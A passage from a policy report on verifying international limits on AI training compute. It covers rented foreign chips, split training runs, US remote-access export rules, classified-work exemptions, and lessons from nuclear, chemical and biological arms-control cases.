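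The customer's state, A, is the only one that can easily question the engineers and test the model. It also has the most to gain from hiding a successful project, and it cannot see the chips. A's firm might not look foreign, because it could rent through a subsidiary registered in C, and international law usually gives a company the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. However, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance that applies US chip controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they operate. A compute agreement should likewise cover a firm's subsidiaries in every country.

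The best rule would probably divide the declarations among the three governments. C would declare the chips and the 7.2 million chip-hours, B would declare who rented them, and A would declare what the chip-hours were used for. The verifier could match the declarations by date and chip serial number, as the OPCW can compare one state's chemical exports with another's imports. Any chip-hours that nobody explained would count against the host, to stop the governments from blaming one another.

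Matching would also expose false claims about what A's domestic chips were doing. Heim and Egan warn that a country might send small computing jobs abroad to free its own chips for training. A could run its chatbot on rented chips in C and present the logs as the work of its domestic chips. Every logged answer would be genuine and pass re-execution, while the domestic chips trained something else. Only C's or B's declaration would show that the chatbot had been running abroad.

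### If the customer's state stays outside the agreement

A treaty binds only the states that join it. If A has not joined, it owes nobody a purpose claim, and B and C have no easy way to get one. B and C would still breach the treaty if they permitted the run.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with non-members partly by forbidding members to help "anyone" do what it prohibits. Since 2000 it has also barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. Members may export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members only with a certificate stating the end use. B and C could likewise refuse to rent large amounts of compute to firms from outside states, or rent it only if the firm agrees by contract to inspection of its code and model. Contracts seem better, because a flat refusal would punish innocent firms and encourage A to build data centres that no inspector can enter.

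If C were the outsider, the problem would be worse, because inspectors could not visit the chips at all. B could still order its company to stop the service, and members could stop selling chips to C. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" of this kind, in which access to advanced chips depends on accepting oversight. They note that the club works only while its members keep their lead in chipmaking.

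### Runs split among several accounts

A customer can also avoid attention by splitting one training run across many accounts, so that no single bill is unusual. Ten accounts with a hundred H100s each could together reach MIRI's ceiling in 29 days. At two dollars per chip-hour, each account's bill would be about $140,000.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare splitting a training run across accounts to splitting up deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit, as money launderers do. The accounts can train one after another, each continuing from the previous account's partly trained model, or train at the same time and exchange updates. The proposed detector first checks each job's total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers. It labels a job as training if the customer declares it as training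 or all three figures exceed their thresholds, and as possible training if only one or two do.

The detector then adds up the compute used by a customer's suspect jobs over every possible period, counting jobs that ran in sequence and parallel jobs that exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, it flags the customer for inspection. This resembles adding up the compute in a model's lineage, except that the total is for a customer instead of a model. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a training job won't defeat the detector, because a customer can add fake activity but cannot remove the computing that the job needs.

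The paper argues for this without reporting a test on real cloud data. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, that they know their customers and report to a central body, and that a developer wants its model within about 18 months. These assumptions suit the 10²⁶ FLOP limit that Seferis and Fist had in mind, under which they would start examining jobs at 10²⁴. Applying the same ratio to MIRI's ceiling would mean examining jobs from 10²², which a hundred H100s reach in three days. Far more than ten firms can rent out a hundred chips, and the detector would flag many more innocent jobs.

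It would also miss ten shell companies that nobody had connected to one owner. Seferis and Fist acknowledge another gap, parallel training with almost no communication. Training with infrequent exchanges, as in the bandwidth test described earlier, has worked for models with up to a billion weights, but they think the remaining traffic would still be noticeable for a very large model. They concede that their method could fail if developers learned to train parts of a model independently and join them at the end.

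Providers would have to compare customers without showing their lists to competitors. Heim and Egan suggest doing this with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals which names appear on both lists and nothing about the others.

### Chinese firms and rented American chips

Most public evidence about training on rented chips abroad concerns Chinese companies. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech rented servers in Indonesia with about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The deal was reportedly worth $100 million, and the operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. At 40% utilisation, the chips could reach MIRI's ceiling in under six days.

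Telepolis also repeats allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia. The US government has accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2.5, of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an American think tank, cites reports that Chinese firms could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's advanced compute by about 60%. These accounts give more detail about who rented the chips than about what the chips were used for.

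Such rentals were widely thought to be lawful. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export because the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. In January 2024 the department proposed that American cloud firms verify their foreign customers and report those that trained very large models. It still had not finalized the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

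Customer checks have since returned through the chip rules. When BIS relaxed its policy on H200 sales to China in January 2026, it made customer checks and remote-access safeguards conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A customer just below that threshold could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days, so the rule would not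 enforce a ceiling like MIRI's.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the threshold applies to linked data centres as a group and that the rule covers installed chips whose use changes later. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS also expects chip sellers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the seller must resolve the problem before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

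The United States claims this authority because the chips depend on its technology, even when it is not the host country or the home country of the owner or customer. It also puts pressure on host countries. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

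The rule depends mostly on who the customer is, but it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. A Chinese retailer could claim that exemption for a large cluster, and someone would then have to check that the chips were not training a language model.

It is unclear whether the rule will survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS itself had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. BIS nevertheless says its rules have barred these rentals since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief.

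### Privacy and trade secrets

Foreign customers have good reasons to fear these records. Heim and colleagues cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist national intelligence work, and US surveillance orders that gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. They propose that providers collect only basic facts and report a customer only when they reasonably suspect a violation. They also recommend confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps a customer's data unreadable even to the machine's owner, so that no government can force the owner to reveal it. The hardware would then have to certify any facts a verifier needed, but the tools for that are not ready.

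Privacy law is another obstacle. The European Union's top court has struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that among allies, a provider could report to the customer's own government, which would pass on some of the information. Between rivals this could backfire, because a provider in B that reported a customer from A to A's government would be warning A that someone had noticed its firm. The provider should report to the verifier at the same time.

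Trade secrets are a particular worry in this market because Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent chips to AI developers and also build their own models. These companies already hold their customers' billing and usage records, so the main new risk arguably comes from sharing them. The code and data are more sensitive. Under the version of MIRI's draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, inspectors would see training data only under supervision, with a log of what they opened and protections against copying. A private firm that refused could lose permission for its run, but a government that rents chips for secret work may also refuse and be much harder to penalise.

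## What if the state says the work is classified?

State A could also answer that its 48 million unexplained chip-hours went to classified government work, and that state B may not see the details. This could easily be true. Intelligence agencies use AI models to translate intercepted calls and search satellite pictures, weapons laboratories simulate warheads, and armies use models for planning, all of which can run on the same chips as a prohibited training run. But a government can classify a prohibited run as easily as a permitted one, and if B accepts this answer once, A can use it again for any chip-hours it doesn't want to explain.

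The amount of computing would not be surprising either. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons on about 44,000 AMD accelerators. Half of them running for 90 days could account for A's missing hours. Each has about the same peak 16-bit speed as an H100, so at 40% utilisation the whole machine could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 hours.

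Amazon said in November 2025 that it would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, across its top-secret, secret and restricted cloud regions. At about one kilowatt per chip, a tenth of that capacity would power 130,000 H100s, enough to reach MIRI's ceiling in a little over five hours. Amazon did not say how much of the capacity would be for classified work, and far less is public about China. B therefore has no normal level of classified use to compare A's claim with.

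### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

A might refuse to open the site even if it is honest, though B may suspect that it is hiding something. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspectors who come to check for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base or how weak the other forces there are.

Their model has two states, one that could arm in secret and one that monitors it. If the future counts about as much as the present, the first state will comply only if

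> (p + d × (1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, d is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt, and k is what the attempt costs. G is how much better off the arming state is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the monitoring state can offer up to that much as a reward for complying.

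With invented values of 100 for G, 20 for S and 1 for k, monitoring has to catch at least 39% of attempts if p is 10%, and at least 94% if p is 20%. A state that can cheat quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring. This is a problem for AI because a large cluster can finish a forbidden run within hours. The model also assumes that everyone notices when arming succeeds. A state could keep a trained AI model secret, so the real requirement may be higher.

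Access also has an upper limit. If monitoring reveals too much, the monitoring state would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe, and sometimes no such level exists. Coe and Vaynman show that the two states can always make a deal when inspection reveals nothing of military value.

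Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies took the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful concealment, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would show how weak its forces were. The great powers managed to limit only large warships, which each could count using its own spies.

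How much secret information an inspection reveals depends largely on what else the site is used for. Coe and Vaynman expect the least trouble where civilian firms own the sites and the press is free, and the most where the army owns them and the government is secretive. A cluster that serves both a chatbot and an intelligence agency has the drawbacks of a military site even if a private company runs it. Mark Daley writes in War on the Rocks that a monitor at such a cluster could learn where the state's computing bottlenecks are and which facilities support national-security work.

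A state can reduce the problem before any inspector arrives by keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible, which *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists as a best practice. If A had put its secret work in a separate building, it could have opened the chatbot's data centre to inspectors without fear of exposing that work.

### Submarine fuel

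Nuclear safeguards have a provision for military work that is secret but allowed. Under the standard agreement, published by FAS, a state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids such a state from making nuclear weapons but not from running a submarine on uranium. Paragraph 14 of the agreement therefore lets the state withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty doesn't prohibit.

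The state first has to tell the IAEA what kind of activity it plans and promise not to make explosives with the material. The two then agree on when safeguards will stop and restart. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to see classified information about it.

Nobody has yet used the provision. In November 2026, no country had concluded such an arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Three were trying:

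- Australia is to get nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help under the AUKUS pact. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026) reported in June that consultations were continuing and that the IAEA was already visiting sites and taking environmental samples. Britain and the United States may transfer nuclear material only once an arrangement is in place, the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, has told the agency's board.
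- Brazil, which is designing its own reactor, told the agency in December 2021 that it wanted to start talks, according to IAEA (2024). Its safeguards agreement has an equivalent provision, Article 13. Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026) found no date for the talks to end.
- South Korea asked for talks in September 2026 and held the first technical meeting on 8 October. Further talks will continue through 2027.

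The Brazilian talks are a clear example of the security objection. Brazil fears that inspections would reveal sensitive details of its submarine. Some people at the IAEA would like Brazil to accept an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who runs the programme, opposes this and told BBC News Brasil that the country cannot negotiate over anything that compromises its defence.

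One objection is that inspectors lose sight of the uranium for months at a time. According to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns*, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in June that his agency needs technical ways to make sure a submarine returns with the same amount of uranium it had when it left harbour. Exceptions may also spread. InDepthNews warned that the Australian and Brazilian programmes could encourage South Korea and Japan to follow.

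China objects to the procedure as well. Its ambassador told the board on 18 November that all member states should decide how the agency monitors South Korea's fuel, and the United States replied that the agency already has authority to negotiate this, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. Parties to a compute agreement would probably have the same dispute over who may grant an exception.

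Paragraph 14 would be a poor model for compute in one important respect. Inspectors can measure uranium when it is returned, but chip-hours cannot be returned, and a state that trained a forbidden model during the exempt period could hand back every chip in perfect condition. Australia's arrangement will have another advantage that a design for compute could copy, because its reactors are due to arrive as sealed units that need no refuelling.

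### Covered equipment at chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exception for military sites. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the convention, the treaty's duties apply to any place under a member's jurisdiction or control, including bases abroad. A base may hold toxic chemicals for permitted military purposes, but inspectors can still ask to see it.

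The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets through managed access. Before a challenge inspection, the host may remove papers, log off computers and cover equipment. It may let inspectors choose a set number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking samples for scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products.

In exchange, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. A bare claim of secrecy carries no such duty. The IAEA could have used a similar procedure during the years Iran kept it out of a building at the Parchin military site.

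Managed access is harder to apply to computing, because inspectors can learn little about a computation by looking at the machine. They can tell something about a covered tank from its size, its smell and where its pipes lead, but a server running a language model looks the same as one training it. There is also no real case to learn from, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 27 years.

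### Exempting classified work altogether

AI laws have mostly exempted military and national security work. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, but it does cover systems that also have civilian uses. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, does not cover national defence. It also doesn't require members to apply its rules to activities that protect national security, provided those activities respect international law.

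Exempting classified work may be reasonable in laws meant mainly to protect citizens from companies and public authorities. In an agreement to stop states from training certain models, the same clause would exempt the organisations most likely to want those models. State A could give a private laboratory a defence contract, move the forbidden training run into an exempt building and truthfully call the work classified, leaving State B with no grounds for further questions.

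With a full exemption for classified work, an honest state would reveal almost nothing except the location of its secret sites, and B's spies could then concentrate on those. Defence ministries would like this design best, and some might refuse to join without it. But under a ceiling as low as MIRI's, the agreement would then bind only commercial developers.

### A fixed exempt quota

Each state could instead keep a fixed number of chips that nobody inspects in a sealed-off building. The verifier would count the chips going in and out. A state would have to register these chips beforehand, so it could not later cite secrecy to excuse a gap that the other state found elsewhere in its declarations.

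To choose the number, B should assume that A will use the whole quota for the worst permitted-looking purpose, a forbidden training run. One H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year:

> 10²⁴ ÷ (1.3 × 10²²) ≈ 79 chips

Under a quota, 79 H100s, or about ten servers, could therefore reach MIRI's ceiling in a year, and eight could reach its post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP. No large intelligence agency would accept a quota that small. If the ceiling were 10²⁶ FLOP, the quota could be about 7,900 chips, still less than a fifth of the number in El Capitan.

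A state could also cheat by spreading a training run over several years, so even those numbers are too generous. It could replace old chips with faster ones if the quota counted chips instead of their combined speed. It could also start from a strong model trained elsewhere and use the whole quota to improve it.

Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because one extra weapon changes the balance of power less when a hundred are already allowed. The same reasoning applies to compute quotas only if a slightly larger model is only slightly more dangerous. MIRI fears that a single model could escape everyone's control, so it would consider a quota that allows one such model a failure.

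An honest state reveals the maximum compute it could be using for secret work. If every state had the same quota and none reported how much of it they used, rivals would learn little from that maximum. They would learn more from the negotiations, because a government that pushed hard for 10,000 chips would reveal roughly how many it needed.

### A yes or no from trusted machines

B could learn whether A complied without learning anything else about the work. The United States, Russia and the IAEA tried this for nuclear inspections. From 1996 to 2002 they worked on devices that would measure the plutonium in a closed container, which might hold part of a warhead, and show only a green or a red light. They built prototypes, but the project ended before anyone used them in routine inspections.

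For compute, A would file sealed fingerprints of its secret logs at the usual times. When B raised a question, the verifier would pick pieces of the log at random, and A would load them onto machines inside its own secure building. The machines would re-run each piece, compare the result with the log and check that the job was a permitted kind. Only a single answer covering the whole period would leave the building.

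At 45% utilisation, A's missing chip-hours were enough for 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run at MIRI's ceiling would have used about 1.3% of that, so about 230 samples would have a 95% chance of including part of it. Both sides could supply the machines, as Cankaya proposes. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that the states verify together, which would run the tests without exposing the data.

With either design, A will want to destroy the machine after the test, in case it has recorded secrets, and B will want to examine it, in case someone has rigged it. Nuclear researchers have suggested making several identical devices, so that one side can choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

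Anyone trying to cheat would have the best chance of doing so by exploiting the test itself, because someone has to define the permitted jobs in advance and no human inspector will see a strange one and ask about it. A forbidden run that nobody foresaw when writing the test could pass. Chemical analysis has the same weakness when the host limits it to scheduled chemicals. Before 2019, such a test would have missed a Novichok because those agents were not yet scheduled.

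An honest state reveals very little if the question is always the same. If B could choose its own questions, it could combine the answers to learn much more. By asking twenty times whether a figure was above some value, and halving the range each time, B could pick out one value from about a million. The agreement would have to fix both the questions and how often B could ask them.

An honest state also risks a false alarm. If a rounding error made one sample fail, B would see only a "no", and A could clear itself only by revealing the secret work.

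Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that a treaty may have to cover this. They still judge that states could verify rules for data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited success in verifying rules for AI-enabled weapons.

### Hardware that cannot train a large model

A state could keep all its secrets if its secret machines could not do the forbidden work. The most practical way to ensure this would be to apply the bandwidth limit described earlier to small groups of chips. A group of sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach MIRI's ceiling. Inspectors could check the wiring while the building was still empty, seal it, and leave before A loaded any secret data. They would return only to check the seals, with the machines switched off and the disks removed.

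This would suit an agency that runs finished models on secret documents, if the models are small enough. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which is too large for the 1.28 terabytes of memory in sixteen H100s.

The bandwidth limit would not suit El Capitan, because a weapons simulation spreads one problem over thousands of chips that have to exchange data as they work. At one megabyte per second, each block in the earlier weather simulation would take 19 seconds to send its 19 megabytes at each step. Weapons laboratories would see the limit as a ban on their work.

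A cheater could try to get data past the limit by a hidden route, so the seals and return visits matter a great deal. Even if the limit holds, a group of sixteen H100s could reach MIRI's post-training cap in about six months, and hundreds of groups could generate synthetic data for a model in another building.

An honest state would reveal how many secret chips it has and how they are connected. It would also assure its rivals that those chips could not quickly switch to training a large model in a crisis. The agreement's limit is meant to provide that assurance, but a general who doubts that the agreement will last would see the inability to switch quickly as a military weakness.

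### Three inspections or seven

A could combine these designs by putting its intelligence work on hardware with limited connections, keeping a very small quota for whatever doesn't fit, and submitting its few large simulation machines to a yes-or-no test that both sides trust, once someone has built it. Until then, the states would have to raise the ceiling, shut the machine down or take each other's word, because nobody has a tested way to reconcile a machine like El Capitan with a ceiling like MIRI's.

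Governments have faced that choice before. Early in 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some on-site inspections were necessary, but inspections could also be used for spying. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from a technical expert.

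They never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, and both countries moved their testing underground.

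## How have civilian explanations for suspected weapons work held up?

Instead of citing secrecy, a government can say that suspicious work had an innocent purpose. The Soviet Union did this after an anthrax outbreak in 1979, and Iraq did it for years about a factory called al-Hakam, but both explanations were false. Iraq later said that some aluminium tubes were for ordinary artillery rockets, not nuclear work. That was true, but the United States didn't believe it and invaded. These disputes show which evidence settled them and how long that took, but three famous cases are not enough to show how often states lie.

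### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million on the eastern side of the Urals. Émigrés brought rumours of an accident at a germ-warfare site to the West that autumn. American analysts then rechecked satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring, as Wampler and Blanton (2001) recount in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city.

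The US embassy asked for an explanation in March 1980. Moscow replied within days that livestock had caught anthrax and that people had fallen ill from eating meat sold against veterinary rules. The explanation mattered because the Biological Weapons Convention allows work with such germs only for protective or other peaceful purposes.

A lot of evidence seemed to fit the meat story. The surrounding region recorded 35 anthrax outbreaks between 1956 and 1968. Soviet doctors toured the United States in April 1988, where they described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and showed photographs of bleeding sores in victims' intestines. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had advised the US government on the outbreak in 1980. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988), he called the account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks, though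 he wanted further study.

The American case also had weaknesses. People kept falling ill for weeks, but specialists then thought that inhaled anthrax appeared within two to six days. US analysts therefore had to assume that some victims had inhaled spores (the bacterium's tough, dormant form) and others had later eaten contaminated beef. An American professor living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. Washington's separate charge that Soviet allies had sprayed a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia was also being discredited.

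Better evidence came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but local pathologists still had notes and preserved tissue from 42 autopsies. Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues (1993) described them in *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak*. The bodies consistently showed damage to the lymph nodes that drain the lungs, which meant the victims had inhaled the spores. Thirty-nine also had sores in the gut, where the blood had carried the infection, but only nine had inflamed lymph nodes near the intestines. The photographs shown in 1988 could therefore have been genuine but misleading.

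Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, then worked out where the victims had been. They used a list of the dead that the government had compiled to compensate families, along with gravestones, hospital lists and interviews with relatives. Of the 66 patients they could map, 60 had worked, lived or attended army classes in a strip about four kilometres long that began at Compound 19. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

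Five of the victims were reservists who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended daytime classes at an army base in the strip, starting on 2 April. Archived readings from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but in fewer than 2% of readings during the rest of April. Defenders of the official story objected that a single day's wind could not explain weeks of illness. But monkey experiments had shown that spores could survive in the lungs for many weeks, so one release was enough to explain the later cases.

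By then Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional Communist Party chief in 1979, had admitted that the outbreak came from an accident at a biological warfare installation. He told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 and a newspaper that May. He gave few details, and the head of his own disarmament committee soon cast doubt on what he had said, so the autopsies and the map were probably better evidence than his admission.

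Meselson and colleagues showed where the spores came from but not what they were for. They estimated that the release was between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, an amount that defensive research could explain. A US intelligence report in 1986 had put it at up to 10 kilograms. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later told PBS Frontline that the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale and that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter.

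Genetic work added only limited evidence. *PCR analysis of tissue samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax victims* (Jackson, Hugh-Jones and colleagues, 1998) found at least four strain types in the tissue, and a Russian general cited the four strains that year as proof that no weapon was involved. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reported bacterial DNA from two victims and found neither a mixture of strains nor any genetic engineering, though it could not rule out mixed strains in other victims. The bacterium looked like a wild strain, but this does little to support the tainted-meat explanation, because the Soviet programme reportedly took its production strain from nature and altered it as little as possible to keep it deadly.

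The admission came after 13 years and the map after 15. Before the admission, Soviet officials considered changing their story. Internal papers in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that they decided in December 1989 to keep saying the outbreak was natural. The following month, the foreign ministry suggested a limited exchange of information with the Americans, but the defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the government had said before.

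### Al-Hakam

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check. UNSCOM's inspectors visited al-Hakam, a guarded plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad, and found fermenters that could grow bacteria in bulk. Iraq said the plant made protein for animal feed and, later, a bacterial insecticide. According to FAS, it denied ever having had an offensive biological programme.

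Inspecting the equipment at Al-Hakam didn't settle whether the plant was civilian, because it did make biopesticide in the 1990s and the same fermenters could grow anthrax. After a visit in 1994, one internal inspection report concluded that the site could not be used for biological weapons. That conclusion infuriated some UNSCOM analysts, according to a former official's account cited by CBW Events.

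The breakthrough came from bookkeeping. In autumn 1994, UNSCOM tried to draw up a balance of the equipment and growth medium that Iraq had acquired. Growth medium is the nutrient mixture in which laboratories and factories grow bacteria. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it in 1988 alone and said it was for hospital laboratories, which use a little to identify infections. But Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year:

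> 39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years' supply

The medium had a shelf life of only four or five years. Much of it also came in large drums, although a hospital would want small packs because the powder spoils soon after opening. Inspectors could account for about 22 tonnes. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) put the unaccounted-for amount at 17 tonnes, or 85 years' supply. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals and that rioters had destroyed it after the war.

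UNSCOM didn't accept this. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* says UNSCOM reported a high risk that Iraq had bought the items, and used some of them, for prohibited work. Iraq had a strong reason to respond, because the Security Council would not consider easing the ban on Iraqi oil exports until UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekéus, was satisfied.

Iraq then confessed in stages. On 1 July 1995 it admitted making biological agents in bulk but still denied putting them into weapons. The Independent reported that Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the man thought to have designed the arms programmes, defected to Jordan on 8 August. Within weeks Iraq admitted that it had filled weapons with the agents, and it led inspectors to boxes of documents on a chicken farm. By October, Ekéus had reported that Iraq had prepared bombs and long-range missile warheads filled with biological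 agents, according to *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*.

Iraq acknowledged making 8,500 litres of liquid anthrax at al-Hakam, according to the Middle East Policy Council, and about 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin in all. UNSCOM had the plant demolished in May and June 1996, nearly five years after its first visit. It had spent three years in the country before drawing up the material balance, which then led to an admission in less than a year.

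### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy 60,000 tubes of a strong aluminium alloy, each 81 millimetres across and 900 millimetres long. Western intelligence agencies intercepted a shipment in Jordan. Tubes of such alloys can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed, so UN rules restricted Iraq's imports of them. In September 2002 the US government said publicly that the tubes were for a nuclear weapons programme.

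Iraq said the tubes were bodies for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket, which its engineers had copied from an Italian design. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy also thought the tubes were more likely meant for rockets than for centrifuges. They were too narrow, too long and too thick-walled to make practical rotors, and Iraq had used tubes of the same size in rockets before. The CIA disagreed, and the main US intelligence estimate of October 2002 adopted its view.

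IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late November 2002. At the rocket factory they found thousands of finished rockets with bodies made of the same alloy as the tubes. Iraq gave them design documents, purchasing records, minutes of committee meetings and samples, and let them interview engineers. On 7 March 2003 the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. He added that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

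The strongest argument against Iraq had been that the tubes were made too precisely for a cheap rocket. US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council in February that the required precision far exceeded American standards for comparable rockets. But his own department's intelligence office had warned him that an American 70-millimetre rocket used the same alloy with similar tolerances. The IAEA traced Iraq's specifications through the committee minutes and found that the engineers had kept tightening the tolerances because the rockets were inaccurate.

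Iraq's record made all this harder to believe. Its government had lied about al-Hakam for four years, and the IAEA had missed a large Iraqi nuclear programme before 1991. Vice-President Dick Cheney said on 16 March that ElBaradei was wrong and that his agency had repeatedly missed what Iraq was doing. The invasion began four days later. American-led investigators who searched the country afterwards concluded in 2004 that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

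The inspectors had needed just over three months, far less than in the other cases, because they could visit the factory and Iraq wanted them to see the evidence. Iraq had also kept the purchase secret for a reason unrelated to nuclear weapons, since it was evading sanctions. A state with smuggled AI chips might hide a legal weather model for the same reason.

### Comparing quantities with needs

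Of the methods that worked, the al-Hakam balance is the closest to compute accounting, but it was applied to a much easier case. A year of hospital use explained about 0.5% of what Iraq had imported in 1988, whereas the honest operator's declared work in the 100,000-chip example explained 78% of its chip-hours. Inefficient software is unlikely to account for a gap of a factor of hundreds, but an explanation that falls short by a quarter may well be true.

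UNSCOM relied heavily on information from Iraq's former suppliers and from other governments. Chipmakers' records of how many chips they sold are a good counterpart to the suppliers' records. Neither kind of record covers what a state makes for itself. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) reported that Iraq worked on producing its own growth medium in the 1990s, though the group found no direct evidence that Iraq used any to grow anthrax after 1991. A state with its own chip factories could similarly add chips to its stock that no foreign supplier has a record of.

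Growth medium was also easier to audit than compute. Inspectors could weigh the 22 tonnes left in the drums, but State A could not show them a stock of unused compute.

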